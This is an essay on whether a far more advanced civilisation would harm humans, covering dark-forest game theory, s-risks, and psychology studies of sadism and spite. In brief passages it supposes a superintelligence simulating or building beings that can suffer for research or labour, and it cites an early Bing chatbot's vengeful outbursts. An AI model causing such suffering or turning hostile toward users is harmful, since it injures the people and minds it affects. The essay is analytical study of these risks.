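# Would a far more advanced civilisation have reason to harm humans? Sadism, status and retribution as motives

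## What is being asked, and what counts as a motive to harm?

An advanced civilisation here means a society whose technology is so far beyond our own that humans could not stop it from doing what it wanted to them. Nobody has found one, but novelists, astronomers and philosophers have asked whether such a society would want to harm humans, and a few have asked more narrowly whether it would want them to suffer.

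Writers on this question have had four sorts of civilisation in mind. The most familiar is extraterrestrial. The second consists of humanity's own descendants, perhaps changed past recognition. *Against the Empire* (2008) takes this future human or "posthuman" society as the prototype for thinking about extraterrestrials too, and notes that most transhumanists (people who favour remaking human nature through technology) expect it to be largely non-biological, made up of robots or minds copied from brains into computers, for example. The third sort creates simulated worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* considers it plausible that a civilisation able to simulate whole worlds in detail would do so for research, such as predicting how other civilisations behave. The simulated inhabitants might be able to feel, though philosophers dispute whether digital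 minds can. The fourth sort consists of machines, which might have outlived or displaced the species that built them. Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien* suggests that an extraterrestrial artificial intelligence could be more dangerous than biological aliens, because its goals might conflict with those of living things and it would be cleverer and more durable.

These categories overlap, since human descendants could be machines and could run simulations. They are still worth separating because a cruel motive would have to arise differently in each, through evolution, inheritance from humans, or design.

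Fiction took up the question first. H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) sent Martians to conquer England, and *Imagining the Alien* (Djorgovski, 2025) traces the alien invasion genre to that book and to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version. Astronomers later disputed whether to send deliberate messages to the stars, which people have done occasionally since a transmission to Venus in 1962. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, no policy limits these transmissions and nobody knows a listener's intentions. Live Science's *Is Stephen Hawking Right About Hostile Aliens?* reports that the physicist thought an alien visit would put humans in the position of Native Americans when Columbus landed. According to the "dark forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, the safest policy is to keep silent and attack the source of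 any signal at once, because a stronger civilisation might annihilate yours and that loss would outweigh any gain from contact.

These fears have little to do with cruelty. Hawking's nomads want planets, and the attacker in the dark forest wants safety, which a quick and painless extinction would achieve. Cruelty for its own sake is discussed more directly in the literature on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth.

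### Why power makes motive the deciding question

Human technology is very young. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) point out in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* that people have had radio for only about a century. Technology evidently develops fast compared with evolution, so two civilisations that began at unrelated times are unlikely to be at the same stage, and any other that exists now has probably been developing for much longer than humanity has. Even a younger civilisation that reached or contacted Earth would be ahead in the relevant respect, because humans cannot yet do the equivalent. Baum and colleagues conclude that contact would probably go however the other side wanted.

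Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, put the claim about age into mathematical form. Let L be the length of time for which a civilisation gives off detectable signs of technology, and let lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean τ. The probability density is then (1/τ)e^(−L/τ), which means many short-lived civilisations and a few very long-lived ones. A civilisation that lasts longer has more chances to be noticed, so Kipping and colleagues weight each lifetime by L. Among the civilisations that somebody detects, the density becomes (L/τ²)e^(−L/τ), and the mean lifetime rises from τ to 2τ. Discovery could come at any point in that life, so the average age at discovery is τ. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the mean lifetime is 1,000 years. Humans would then find civilisations at an average age of 1,000 years, against 500 if long life gave no advantage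 in being found. (An old forest works the same way. Very old trees are a tiny share of all the trees that will ever grow there, and a much larger share of those standing on a given day.)

Nobody knows τ, and the only evidence is that humanity has lasted this long. Starting from a deliberately uninformative assumption about τ, Kipping and colleagues find that first contact is more likely to be with an older civilisation if the largest mean lifetime one is prepared to consider exceeds about 2.7 times humanity's present technological age, which is an easy condition to meet. The conclusion would reverse if civilisations became so much harder to detect with age that the long-lived ones were less likely to be noticed over their whole existence. Kipping and colleagues also concede that greater age does not guarantee superior technology, though one would expect it.

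No such argument is needed for the makers of a simulated world, because they control the laws their creatures live under. Descendants and machines could build on everything humans already know.

Between rough equals, a hostile party may hold back because it fears how the other would respond. A large enough gap in power removes that restraint. The stronger party's behaviour then depends on what it wants, how much effort and resources it would need to get it, and whether anyone on its own side objects.

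### By-product, means and end

A farmer ploughs a field and crushes a nest of mice. A robber twists a man's arm until he gives up his wallet. A boy torments his younger brother, with nobody watching, because he wants to see him cry.

The farmer would plough the same way if there were no mice, so the harm to them is a by-product, and the only thing to explain about his attitude to them is that he did not care enough to stop. The robber and the boy, however, each need a victim and have to understand that the victim can be hurt. CARTA, a research centre on human origins, makes this point about torture, which it says depends on recognising that the other person will feel the act as pain, whether the torturer is after punishment, a confession or pleasure. The robber wants the pain instrumentally, for what it brings, while the boy wants it intrinsically, for its own sake.

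The robber and the boy differ in when they have reason to stop. The robber has no use for more pain once he has the wallet, and he would have preferred the man to hand it over straight away. The boy may stop because he gets bored or hears a parent on the stairs, but nothing he gains from his brother's crying makes further crying useless to him. So only harm as an end gives someone a reason to prolong suffering after it has stopped being useful for anything else, and to keep a victim alive for that purpose.

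Harm done for practical goals can still be very large, because some of those goals are never finished and the harm can go on for generations. The Center on Long-Term Risk classes most of the suffering under slavery as incidental, something slaveholders permitted because they gave their victims no moral weight, but it classes corporal punishment as intended. It also notes that meat production was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, and hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. When harm is a by-product or a means, though, an alternative can remove the reason for it. If the farmer, the robber or the slaveholder had an easier way to get the same thing without the victim, they would no longer have that reason to do harm. An advanced civilisation would presumably have a great many such alternatives, but none would satisfy a member who wants the suffering itself.

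### Sadism, spite, retribution and status

Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, defines sadism as "an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering", which may hold always or only in certain circumstances. Psychologists more often define a sadist as someone who takes pleasure in another's pain. A person can meet Buhler's definition without meeting this one. For example, a woman might believe that the man who ruined her family deserves to suffer, work to make it happen, and then feel that things are as they should be, without enjoying his suffering.

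The wider definition is easier to apply to non-human minds because it depends on what an agent pursues, not on whether a machine or an alien feels pleasure. But it also uses the same word for a torturer and a stern believer in just deserts. Buhler accepts that the two may need separating for practical purposes.

Much behaviour that looks sadistic probably isn't. The crowd at a bullfight may enjoy the danger and the skill and feel nothing for the bull. A cat that plays with an injured bird most likely doesn't know that the bird is suffering. A rough test of sadism is whether the agent would be just as content if the victim felt nothing, as the cat presumably would be.

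Much of the human evidence comes from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sadism, and these contain the same confusion. One scale includes the statement "Watching a fist-fight excites me", which many boxing fans could endorse. Another has "I have humiliated others to keep them in line", which describes a means of control. Buhler regards "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment" as a much better indicator, but even that enjoyment might come more from dominating someone than from their pain.

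Spite is an intrinsic wish to frustrate what another being wants, whether or not that being suffers. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, a companion essay by Buhler, takes its account of spite from Nicolas Macé and colleagues and compares it with sadism. Someone who makes a show of eating meat because they want to upset a vegetarian is both spiteful and sadistic. Someone who breaks a promise to a dead man just because he had cared about it is only spiteful. A purely spiteful civilisation might be satisfied with wrecking human plans, without checking how anyone felt about it. Buhler adds that spite can be useful in some settings, since an agent known to retaliate even when this harms itself is harder to bully.

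Retribution means making a wrongdoer suffer only because the suffering is deserved. Punishing a thief to discourage other thieves is not retribution, because the punishment is a means to deterrence. Retribution is the punishment people would still want if deterrence and reform were fully taken care of, and the Center on Long-Term Risk holds that people commonly do want some. It is a conditional form of sadism on Buhler's definition, but it still deserves its own name. Retribution targets people for what they have done, or what the punisher believes they have done, and in principle it can be satisfied once they have suffered as much as they deserve. It can also appeal to people who find cruelty repulsive.

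Status is rank in the eyes of one's peers. An individual can gain it by being feared (dominance) or admired (prestige). Harm done for status is a means to rank, even when the agent wants rank for its own sake, and it serves no purpose without an audience. But a ruler who holds his position by displays of brutality can't stop after the first one, so harm done for status may persist as sadistic harm does, even when no sadism is involved. Real cases will often involve mixed motives. A dictator who savagely punishes rule-breakers may believe they deserve it and also want to display his power.

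### Three questions and one known case

Whether an advanced civilisation would harm humans out of any of these motives depends on whether the motive arises there, whether it survives as the society advances, and whether those who have it can act on it. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* considers versions of the first and third questions, asking how far sadistic agents exist and how far they can gain decisive influence. The second question matters because a very old civilisation has had a long time to lose any motives it started with. *Against the Empire* holds that biological drives would become largely irrelevant once a society was no longer biological. An article in Scientific American takes a similar view of electronic descendants, which would no longer be shaped by natural selection and might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation.

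The answer must be yes at all three stages, so the chances multiply. If, purely for illustration, each stage had an even chance of a yes given a yes at the one before, the combined chance would be one in eight. The last question is harder to answer if the civilisation is divided. Baum and colleagues point out that humans would probably be bitterly divided over how to treat extraterrestrial visitors, and the visitors might be just as divided over humans. There may then be no single answer to what the civilisation wants, and a motive confined to one faction could still matter if that faction were free to act on it.

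All the direct evidence on these questions comes from a single technological species. Kipping and colleagues face the same problem with lifetimes, where they have only one example and it has not yet ended. Human cruelty shows that intelligence and technology do not exclude cruelty, but a single case can't show how common it is. Human history provides plenty of evidence on two of the three questions, how cruel motives arise and what cruel people manage to do with power. It provides almost none on whether such motives survive in an advanced civilisation, because no human society has become one.

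The usual error is to project human traits onto aliens. Djorgovski finds that nearly all imagined aliens, like the gods before them, are copies of human bodies, history and psychology, and suspects that this may reflect a built-in limit of the human mind. Kipping and colleagues decline to predict the effects of contact for much this reason. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, goes further and dismisses Hawking's warning as a "primitive extrapolation" from human geopolitics. Borisenko argues that hostile civilisations will be rare anomalies, because peaceful ones can band together for defence and so outlast them. But Borisenko also extrapolates from Earth, by treating hostility as a product of scarcity, as it often is among terrestrial animals, and assuming that ending scarcity would end hostility everywhere. The argument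 also covers only attacks on neighbours who have allies, not how a civilisation would treat beings who can neither retaliate nor join an alliance.

A more careful way to infer motives is to identify what produced a motive in humans and then consider whether the same cause would operate in the other case. We could expect competition for rank wherever intelligent animals live in groups, but not a custom that grew out of one religion. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar forms and behaviour, gives this some support, although Djorgovski notes that the known examples all shared one planet. Such inferences are strongest for human descendants, who would start with human motives and keep them unless something removed them. They are weaker for evolved extraterrestrials, and weakest for machines that no process like human evolution had shaped. The makers of simulated worlds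 might belong to any of these groups.

Djorgovski hopes that artificial intelligence, as a kind of alien mind already on Earth, will give some insight into what other alien minds could be like. It may, but it is not an independent example, because people built it and trained much of it on human writing. It can pick up human vices from that writing. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the vengeful outbursts of an early chatbot on Microsoft's Bing search engine as an example.

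## Would it harm us for practical reasons, without cruelty?

Most writing about hostile aliens assumes that they would want something humans have, or want humans out of the way. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, gives a reason to start with these practical motives. Lane argues that a civilisation needs to survive and obtain resources whatever its ultimate goals, so almost any intelligent agent should have those two aims. Because they don't depend on a human kind of psychology, we can attribute them to an alien or a machine with more confidence than we can attribute cruelty.

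Baum and colleagues divided advanced civilisations that would harm humans on purpose into two types. A selfish civilisation intrinsically values only things about itself, such as its own members' lives and welfare, and might eat, enslave or attack humans. A universalist civilisation values the same things equally wherever they occur, so if it values life, it values a human life as much as one of its own. It could still destroy humanity if it believed that others could use the Earth's resources to support more lives.

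It might also see humans as a threat to others. If it values civilisations as such, notices how many species humans have wiped out, and doubts that humans will change, it might destroy human civilisation to protect the rest. It would have reason to act early, because an expanding civilisation becomes harder to destroy. Baum and colleagues point out that greenhouse gases are altering the spectrum of the Earth's atmosphere, which distant observers could detect, and they advise humanity not to look like a rapidly expanding species. Peter Turchin, who studies how historical societies evolve, has a similar worry. In *Aliens*, he imagines morally advanced visitors so appalled by how humans manage the planet that they suddenly cut the population to 500 million.

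Baum and colleagues' scheme has no category for sadism or retribution. A sadist isn't selfish in their sense, because a sadist cares intrinsically about what someone else feels. Nor is a sadist like their universalists, who all want to promote something like life, happiness or healthy ecosystems. A belief that every wrongdoer in the galaxy ought to suffer would be universalist in form, but it isn't among their scenarios. These omissions are not evidence that such motives are unlikely. Baum and colleagues assign no probabilities, and they warn that the large number of harmful scenarios they list does not make harm likely.

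### Land, food, labour and entertainment

Earth is probably the most tempting thing humans have. Turchin calls it "prime real estate" because many aliens could be adapted to similar conditions. A reader of his blog replied that probably a hundred such planets have no technological species for every one that does, and that a settler would sensibly choose one of the hundred. According to Korhonen's *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), earlier studies of interstellar invasions and resource grabs usually concluded that practical difficulties made any real gain doubtful.

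Baum and colleagues also argue that a civilisation that kept expanding exponentially would probably have reached us by now, so either no civilisation does this or those that try it collapse. A long-lived civilisation has therefore probably learned to manage the resources it has. Their exception is a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which spreads as fast as it can without collapsing. It would want the Earth even if there were empty planets elsewhere. It would kill or displace humans who got in its way, and any suffering would be incidental.

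Food is a much weaker motive. Predation is common on Earth because eating other organisms can be more efficient than making everything from scratch, but Baum and colleagues note that the molecules of terrestrial life may have the wrong handedness for an alien to digest. Travelling between stars for food would also use far more energy than the food provided. If a ship travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, for example, each kilogram aboard would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy, roughly forty million times the food energy in a kilogram of meat.

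Enslaving humans for their labour would cause prolonged suffering, since slaves have to stay alive to work. But Baum and colleagues, following the astronomers Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan, expect that any society able to travel between stars would already have machines to do its work. Human workers, unlike machines, would also need food, shelter and someone to keep them obedient.

Shklovskii and Sagan took entertainment more seriously, suggesting in 1966 that humans might have some rare talent without knowing it. They recalled a remark by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that people keep sea lions in captivity partly because the animals can balance a ball on their noses. A civilisation that wanted real human performers might have no substitute for them. The likely result is captivity, which could be comfortable or miserable depending on how much the keepers knew or cared about human needs.

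Simulated entertainment could involve far more victims. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes game worlds where players kill characters by the thousand, as they do in computer games now, but the characters can feel. If the players only want a convincing battle, characters that feel nothing would serve just as well and would probably need less computing power. A player who would be disappointed to learn that the characters felt nothing wants something other than a convincing battle.

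### The case for striking first

Shklovskii and Sagan also suggested that a civilisation might want to be the only power in the galaxy and remove others as they got in its way. The dark forest argument says that even a civilisation with no such ambition should attack. It needs roughly these premises, of which the first two come straight from Liu's novel:

1. Every civilisation wants above all to survive.
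2. Civilisations keep growing, but the supply of matter is fixed, so any two are potential rivals.
3. Neither can reliably find out what the other intends.
4. A weak civilisation can become a dangerous one before there is time to learn more about it.
5. A strike is cheap and likely to succeed.

Let p be the chance that another civilisation will eventually destroy you if you leave it alone, L the value of what you would lose, and c the value of the resources needed for a strike that prevents this. Striking is worthwhile if pL > c. When L is everything your civilisation has and c is one weapon, a very small p is enough.

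Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis defend the premise about intentions in *A Game of Stars* (2018). They argue that exchanging signals would not produce real understanding, because people learn an unknown language by interacting with its speakers, and a message between stars arrives without any shared context. Each side may then attack for fear that the other will, which they call a Hobbesian trap. They still think it might be premature to conclude that humans ought to strike first.

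*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) defends the premise about sudden danger. For a civilisation travelling at almost the speed of light, a year in the rest of the galaxy can pass in under an hour. Dangerous rivals could arise almost at once by its clocks, which would give it a strong motive to hide or to send out probes that destroy potential enemies in advance. This argument applies only to civilisations that live at such speeds.

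An attack could still be likely in a crowded galaxy. Navarro and Pereau, in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, model many civilisations that would each gain v if a newly discovered one were removed, though whichever attacked it would lose c. Each would rather another attacked, but as their number grows, the chance that at least one does approaches 1 − c/v. If c were a hundredth of v, for example, that limit would be 99 per cent.

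But others may witness the strike. If it has a chance q of revealing the attacker to somebody who then destroys it, striking is worthwhile only when pL > c + qL. The enormous loss L appears on both sides, so when c is small, this roughly means that p must be greater than q. The attacker may have no good estimate of either. Korhonen supposes that an attacker is 95 per cent sure that it has identified its target, and equally sure that it has hit it, destroyed it, and provoked no undetected civilisation into replying. Multiplying these four probabilities still leaves a 19 per cent chance of punishment. Humans can't retaliate across interstellar space today, so an attacker would have to worry mainly about the onlookers.

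Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, turned the worry about onlookers into a theorem. Time runs in steps, and a civilisation that wants to survive as long as possible has located one neighbour. Let m be the extra steps it expects to survive by striking, compared with doing nothing, if nobody else acts. In the worst case unseen others punish the strike, and would have helped the civilisation if it had held back. Striking then costs it up to a(n − 1) steps, where n is the number of steps after the first and a is its chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks it. If w is the probability that unseen others act, striking is the better choice whatever else the civilisation believes about them only when

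(1 − w)m ≥ w·a(n − 1), or w ≤ m / (m + a(n − 1)).

In Dam's illustrative example, the neighbour is a known aggressor that attacks at every opportunity, and a = 0.9. With two later steps, m is 0.722 and the limit on w is 0.445. With two hundred later steps, the limit falls to 0.039.

The limit is below one half for every course of action, so the theorem counts against unconditional advice to cooperate as much as against unconditional advice to attack. A civilisation with definite beliefs about who else is out there could still have good reason to strike. But facts about its neighbour alone can't justify a strike, contrary to the dark forest argument.

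Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the possibility of civilisations we have not detected. If humans found one civilisation close by, that would suggest that many more exist and that something has been stopping them from attacking. If both sides reasoned this way, neither would expect an attack, so neither would have reason to strike first out of fear. Jebari and Asker do not establish what prevents the attacks, though, and the undetected civilisations might have survived by hiding.

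The argument also treats a civilisation as one calculating mind. Lindsey objects that political scientists have already criticised the same assumption about states, according to a summary of his paper in *SETI in 2022* (Wright, Huston and colleagues, 2024). A divided civilisation might fail to launch an attack that its strategists recommended, or one faction might launch it against everyone else's wishes.

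Humans are at most a future danger to a far more advanced civilisation. In a model by Kuusela and Roy, reviewed by Dam, strong civilisations attack weaker ones when they expect to be overtaken and are unsure of the weaker ones' intentions. A civilisation with a large and secure lead could watch from nearby and wait. If it did attack, killing all humans quickly would be enough to remove the danger.

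### Research and leverage

Research could cause more suffering than a war of extermination because it might last much longer. Sotala and Gloor discuss a superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human, that simulates people in enough detail for them to be conscious. It could put them in various situations to study psychology or social behaviour, then destroy them. It could also rerun the evolution of life on Earth, perhaps to estimate how often other civilisations arise, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals.

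The researcher in such a case wants only accurate results, but pain and fear affect what people do, so a simulation that left out these feelings might give the wrong answer. If a cruder model could predict the same behaviour without conscious minds, the researcher would have good reason to switch to it, because it would use less computing power. The researcher would also have no reason to continue the simulation after getting an answer, and might then delete the simulated people, ending their lives as well as their suffering.

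Sotala and Gloor cite West's view that people who cause suffering for convenience are generally "not evil, just lazy". Cheaper meat grown from cells could end factory farming, much as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. West concedes that the pursuit of efficiency might also lead to new kinds of suffering. A civilisation that gave human pain no weight would choose a painless method only if it took fewer resources. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence might build workers that can feel pain if pain were the most efficient way to guide their behaviour, and that it would keep using them as long as it had work to do.

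A civilisation in conflict with another powerful agent that cares about humans could also make them suffer, or threaten to, to extract concessions. It would normally prefer to get them without carrying out the threat, and ordinary bargaining might get it more at less risk. Threats gain nothing if the other agent is known never to give in to them. But if the other agent refuses, the civilisation may carry out the threat to make its next one credible, and it needs living victims to do so. Of all the practical motives, this one comes closest to sadism in its effects. It also requires the most conditions, since the other agent must care about humans, have something worth extorting, and be unable to just protect them.

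### Estimates from human history

Some writers have tried to use the human record to judge how likely hostility is. Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, argues that evolution is predictable enough for intelligent aliens to resemble humans closely. In a 2011 study quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Study: If aliens exist, they probably want to destroy us*, he wrote that "our far-from-glorious history" should therefore "give us pause for thought". In *Predicting extraterrestrials*, a lecture summary, Conway Morris (2011) wrote that the popular belief that aliens would be repulsively unfamiliar is almost certainly wrong, but that the belief that they would be very dangerous "may well be correct".

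He fears that extraterrestrials would be greedy, and infers this from their likely bodies and brains. But even if evolution produces similar animals on different planets, they may no longer be short of land and minerals by the time they can travel between stars. Turchin is pessimistic for a different reason. He observes that wars between culturally dissimilar peoples are more likely to end in atrocity and genocide, because people find it easier to think of a very different enemy as less than human. Extraterrestrials wouldn't need to convince themselves that we aren't like them, and might exterminate humans as people exterminate pests. That analogy again suggests killing without any wish to cause pain.

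In *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, Caballero (2022) based his estimate on humanity's own record of invasions. He counted 51 countries that had invaded another between 1915 and 2022, and multiplied each one's share of all invasions by its share of world military spending. For the United States, this gives 8.9 per cent times 38 per cent, or about 3.4 per cent. He added up the results and divided by the world's 195 countries to get a probability of 0.026 per cent, with an upper limit of 0.028 per cent, that humanity would invade another inhabited planet. Invasions had been falling by 1.15 per cent a year. Caballero extended that trend over the 260 years he expected humanity to need to reach 10¹⁶ watts of energy use, which lowered the probability to 0.0014 per cent. Multiplying this by an upper estimate of 15,785 civilisations in the galaxy gives 0.22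 malicious civilisations.

Wright and colleagues report that Taylor published a rebuttal criticising the methodology. The calculation has serious faults. It treats a country's share of the world's invasions as the probability that the country will invade anyone, and it divides by the number of countries, so the answer depends on how people have drawn borders. The same wars in a world of 390 countries could halve the result. Caballero also concludes that sending a message to a habitable planet carries less risk than the impact of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, but he compares a risk per message with a risk per year. His arithmetic is also wrong, because 0.22 malicious civilisations among his 40 billion habitable planets is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cent, a hundredth of the figure he prints. None of these numbers should affect anyone's estimate of the danger, and even correct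 ones would measure the risk of invasion, not cruelty.

### What being left alone shows

As far as anyone knows, no aliens have attacked the Earth, and the simplest explanation is that there are none. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) finds that, given the scientific uncertainties, there is a substantial probability that humans are alone. Conway Morris also infers from the silence that nobody is there. Many planetary systems are billions of years older than ours, and he told an interviewer that he would have expected visitors to have eaten us "on toast back in the Cambrian". According to the University of Cambridge, he still held in a later study that human-like aliens should have evolved elsewhere, yet we appear to be alone.

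Distance would also explain the silence. Humans have been leaking radio signals for about a century, so only a civilisation within roughly 50 light-years could have heard one and got a reply or a weapon here by now, even at the speed of light. Humans have also searched little of the galaxy. If it held 10,000 technological species, astronomers would have to search between 10 and 20 million stars, on average, to find one, according to Centauri Dreams' *Exploring the Contact Paradox* (2020). Breakthrough Listen, a major search project, plans to cover a million. Even a galaxy with conquerors might have quiet regions. In the simulations of *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), dominant civilisations left large gaps between their colonies, where small civilisations survived.

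Other civilisations may also know about humans but be uninterested or holding back. Baum and colleagues discuss the "zoo hypothesis", on which civilisations deliberately leave the Earth alone, like a wildlife reserve. Civilisations might instead be silent because they are all hiding out of fear, as the dark forest argument recommends. However, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* points out that any explanation of this kind has to hold for almost every civilisation, because a few exceptions would break the silence.

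The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is evidence against a galaxy full of old civilisations that expand quickly and attack or occupy whatever they find. It is about equally strong evidence against a galaxy full of friendly ones that expand quickly and introduce themselves. It doesn't show what a distant or hidden civilisation would want. There is also a selection effect, because people whose planet had been destroyed would not be around to consider the question. Human descendants and future machines do not exist yet, so the silence is no evidence about them.

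## Could its members want us to suffer for its own sake?

A civilisation that wanted suffering for its own sake would have a reason to prolong it, which none of these practical aims would provide, and some humans do want this. Psychologists have mostly studied sadism motivated by pleasure, and until fairly recently they looked for it mainly among violent criminals. They now call the milder form found in the general population "everyday sadism".

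### Experiments on everyday sadism

*Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) tested whether people who admit on a questionnaire to enjoying cruelty will also choose it. In the first experiment, 71 psychology students each picked one of four unpleasant jobs: killing pill bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching noise, and a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. Nineteen students chose to kill and nineteen to help. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on sadism had about 2.1 times the odds of choosing to kill. This figure controls for gender, fear of bugs and the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy (callous, antisocial behaviour), narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Among students with high sadism scores,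 those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who didn't.

In the second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against an invented opponent. Whoever won a round could blast the loser with noise, and the opponent always chose not to. Among participants who could blast without doing any work first, sadism and psychopathy both predicted stronger blasts. Sadists also became more aggressive once they saw that the opponent would not fight back. Other participants had to count letters in a page of nonsense text before each blast. Among them, sadism correlated at 0.40 with how often they did this work (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation for psychopathy was 0.22, which could easily have been chance.

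Buckels and colleagues' data are weaker than their conclusion that only sadists would work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. After adjustment for the Dark Triad, the link between sadism and working to hurt someone had a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the degrees of freedom imply that the analysis covered fewer than 30 people. The result with the bugs is also not significant without adjusting for gender and fear of bugs.

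*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) provides much stronger evidence, from eight studies with 2,255 participants. Participants could, for example, blast someone with harsh noise or decide how much hot sauce a person who hated spicy food had to eat. Those with higher sadism scores were more aggressive, even when the analysis controlled for impulsivity, general aggressiveness and other dark traits. They were often as harsh to innocent people as to people who had insulted them.

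One of the eight studies comes close to a direct test of sadism. Chester describes it in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The experimenters told half the participants that their noise had given the victim a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been only slightly annoying. Sadists enjoyed the aggression more than non-sadists did only if they believed the victim had suffered. If they believed the noise had done no harm, they enjoyed it less, so they were not simply enjoying the game or the noise.

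The pleasure did not last, and the sadistic participants soon felt sadder and angrier. Chester told the University of Kentucky that the team had expected the opposite. He compares the low mood to a hangover and suggests that sadists might look for another victim to relieve it. That is a guess, and guilt or disappointment would explain the mood just as well. If he is right, though, a sadist would have no natural stopping point.

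Later reviews confirm that sadism is linked with aggression, but the link is harder to interpret because sadism overlaps with psychopathy. *A systematic review and meta-analysis examining the relationship between everyday sadism and aggression* (Thomas and Egan, 2022) pooled the earlier studies. Science Times (2022) reports that it found a moderate relationship with aggression offline and a strong one with trolling, which means deliberately upsetting people online. *Testing the distinction between sadism and psychopathy* (Bonfá-Araujo, Machado and colleagues, 2025) then examined 185 studies of 104,452 people and found that the two traits overlap substantially. The newest review, *Psychopathy and Sadism* (Quinapanta-Castro, Suárez López and colleagues, 2026), covers 18 studies, mostly of offenders and patients, and gives a pooled correlation of only 0.24 between the traits. But in a sample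 from outside prisons and clinics, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.98 after correction for measurement error, which would make the two scales nearly interchangeable.

A high sadism score may therefore mostly reflect callousness, and a callous person needs some other reason to hurt anyone. But callousness alone can't explain the migraine result, because someone who didn't care about the victim would have no reason to be disappointed by a harmless noise.

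### What questionnaires can and cannot show

Around 7 per cent of students report some sadism, according to Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Sadism and Personality Disorders*. The true figure may be higher, since few people like to admit to it. It could also be lower, because many of the scales contain ambiguous items. Buhler noticed the problem in two scales, and Foulkes (2019), in *Sadism*, found at least one such item in most of them, such as "I know how to hurt someone with words alone", which almost anyone could truthfully say.

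Some of the scales also count a desire for power as sadism. Foulkes prefers to define the trait by pleasure alone, partly because people who want power over a victim may want it for the pleasure it brings. This doesn't settle whether they enjoy the victim's pain or only their control over the victim. Foulkes accepts that the two may be impossible to separate in sexual crimes, because signs of suffering are also signs of control. The difference would matter in an advanced civilisation because it would have complete control over humans, so members who enjoyed only control would not need to hurt anyone to be sure they had it.

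Some people outside prisons say in questionnaires that they enjoy hurting others, and on average they behave accordingly. This research doesn't show how much suffering they would choose if nothing stood in their way. The harms in the laboratory were loud noises and hot sauce, and most participants were young and well educated. Crime records show that the preference can be much stronger. Foulkes cites studies in which between 19 and 40 per cent of the sexual crimes examined were motivated by arousal at the victim's suffering. In another comparison, offenders diagnosed with sexual sadism were more likely than other sex offenders to plan the crime in advance and to prolong it.

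Wanting someone to suffer may also be distinct from enjoying it. *Disentangling Counter-Empathy* describes a study in which people read short accounts of someone being harmed. Everyday sadism had a correlation of 0.44 with willingness to inflict similar harm, but only 0.22 with positive feelings about it. These answers were about imaginary cases, but they are a reason not to treat pleasure as the whole of sadism.

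In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) put people in a position closer to that of a very powerful being. Participants had repeated chances to harm anonymous strangers at no cost to themselves, and the victims could not tell that anyone had harmed them on purpose. Most participants were consistent, and they generally did either no harm or as much as the rules allowed. If that pattern held elsewhere, removing the cost and the risk of discovery would leave many people harmless and let others do as much harm as they could.

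### How a taste for suffering could evolve

Buhler collects several explanations of how humans came to have such preferences, and more than one may be true. The first is that these preferences make punishment reliable. Suppose a neighbour steals your food. Going after him takes time and risks injury, and the food is gone anyway, so a purely calculating person might do nothing and soon be robbed again. Someone who badly wants the thief to suffer will go after him regardless, and thieves learn to choose other victims. Wanting to see him suffer also makes the avenger check that the punishment has worked.

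The second explanation is intimidation. A group that visibly delights in its enemies' pain may frighten other groups into giving way, and Buhler suggests that public torture may have originated this way. The third explanation applies the same idea to rivals within the group. An individual who likes making others suffer will keep asserting dominance over them, and so gain better access to food and mates. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* offers some support for this. It reports brain scans in which two regions involved in reward were larger in people who punished out of spite than in people who punished to uphold fairness, and speculates that the spiteful ones were defending their rank. But the size of a brain region is weak evidence of what somebody enjoys.

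Nell (2006), in *Cruelty's rewards*, proposed a fourth explanation, which starts with hunting. Chasing and killing prey is hard and dangerous. Nell argues that predators evolved to find the sights and sounds of the hunt, such as the prey's struggles, cries and blood, rewarding in themselves, which kept them going until they could eat. Early humans found the same things rewarding when they hunted. About 1.5 million years ago, human ancestors became able to understand that other creatures have minds, and so to cause pain deliberately. They then used cruelty for punishment, amusement and social control, and cruel individuals gained power and mates.

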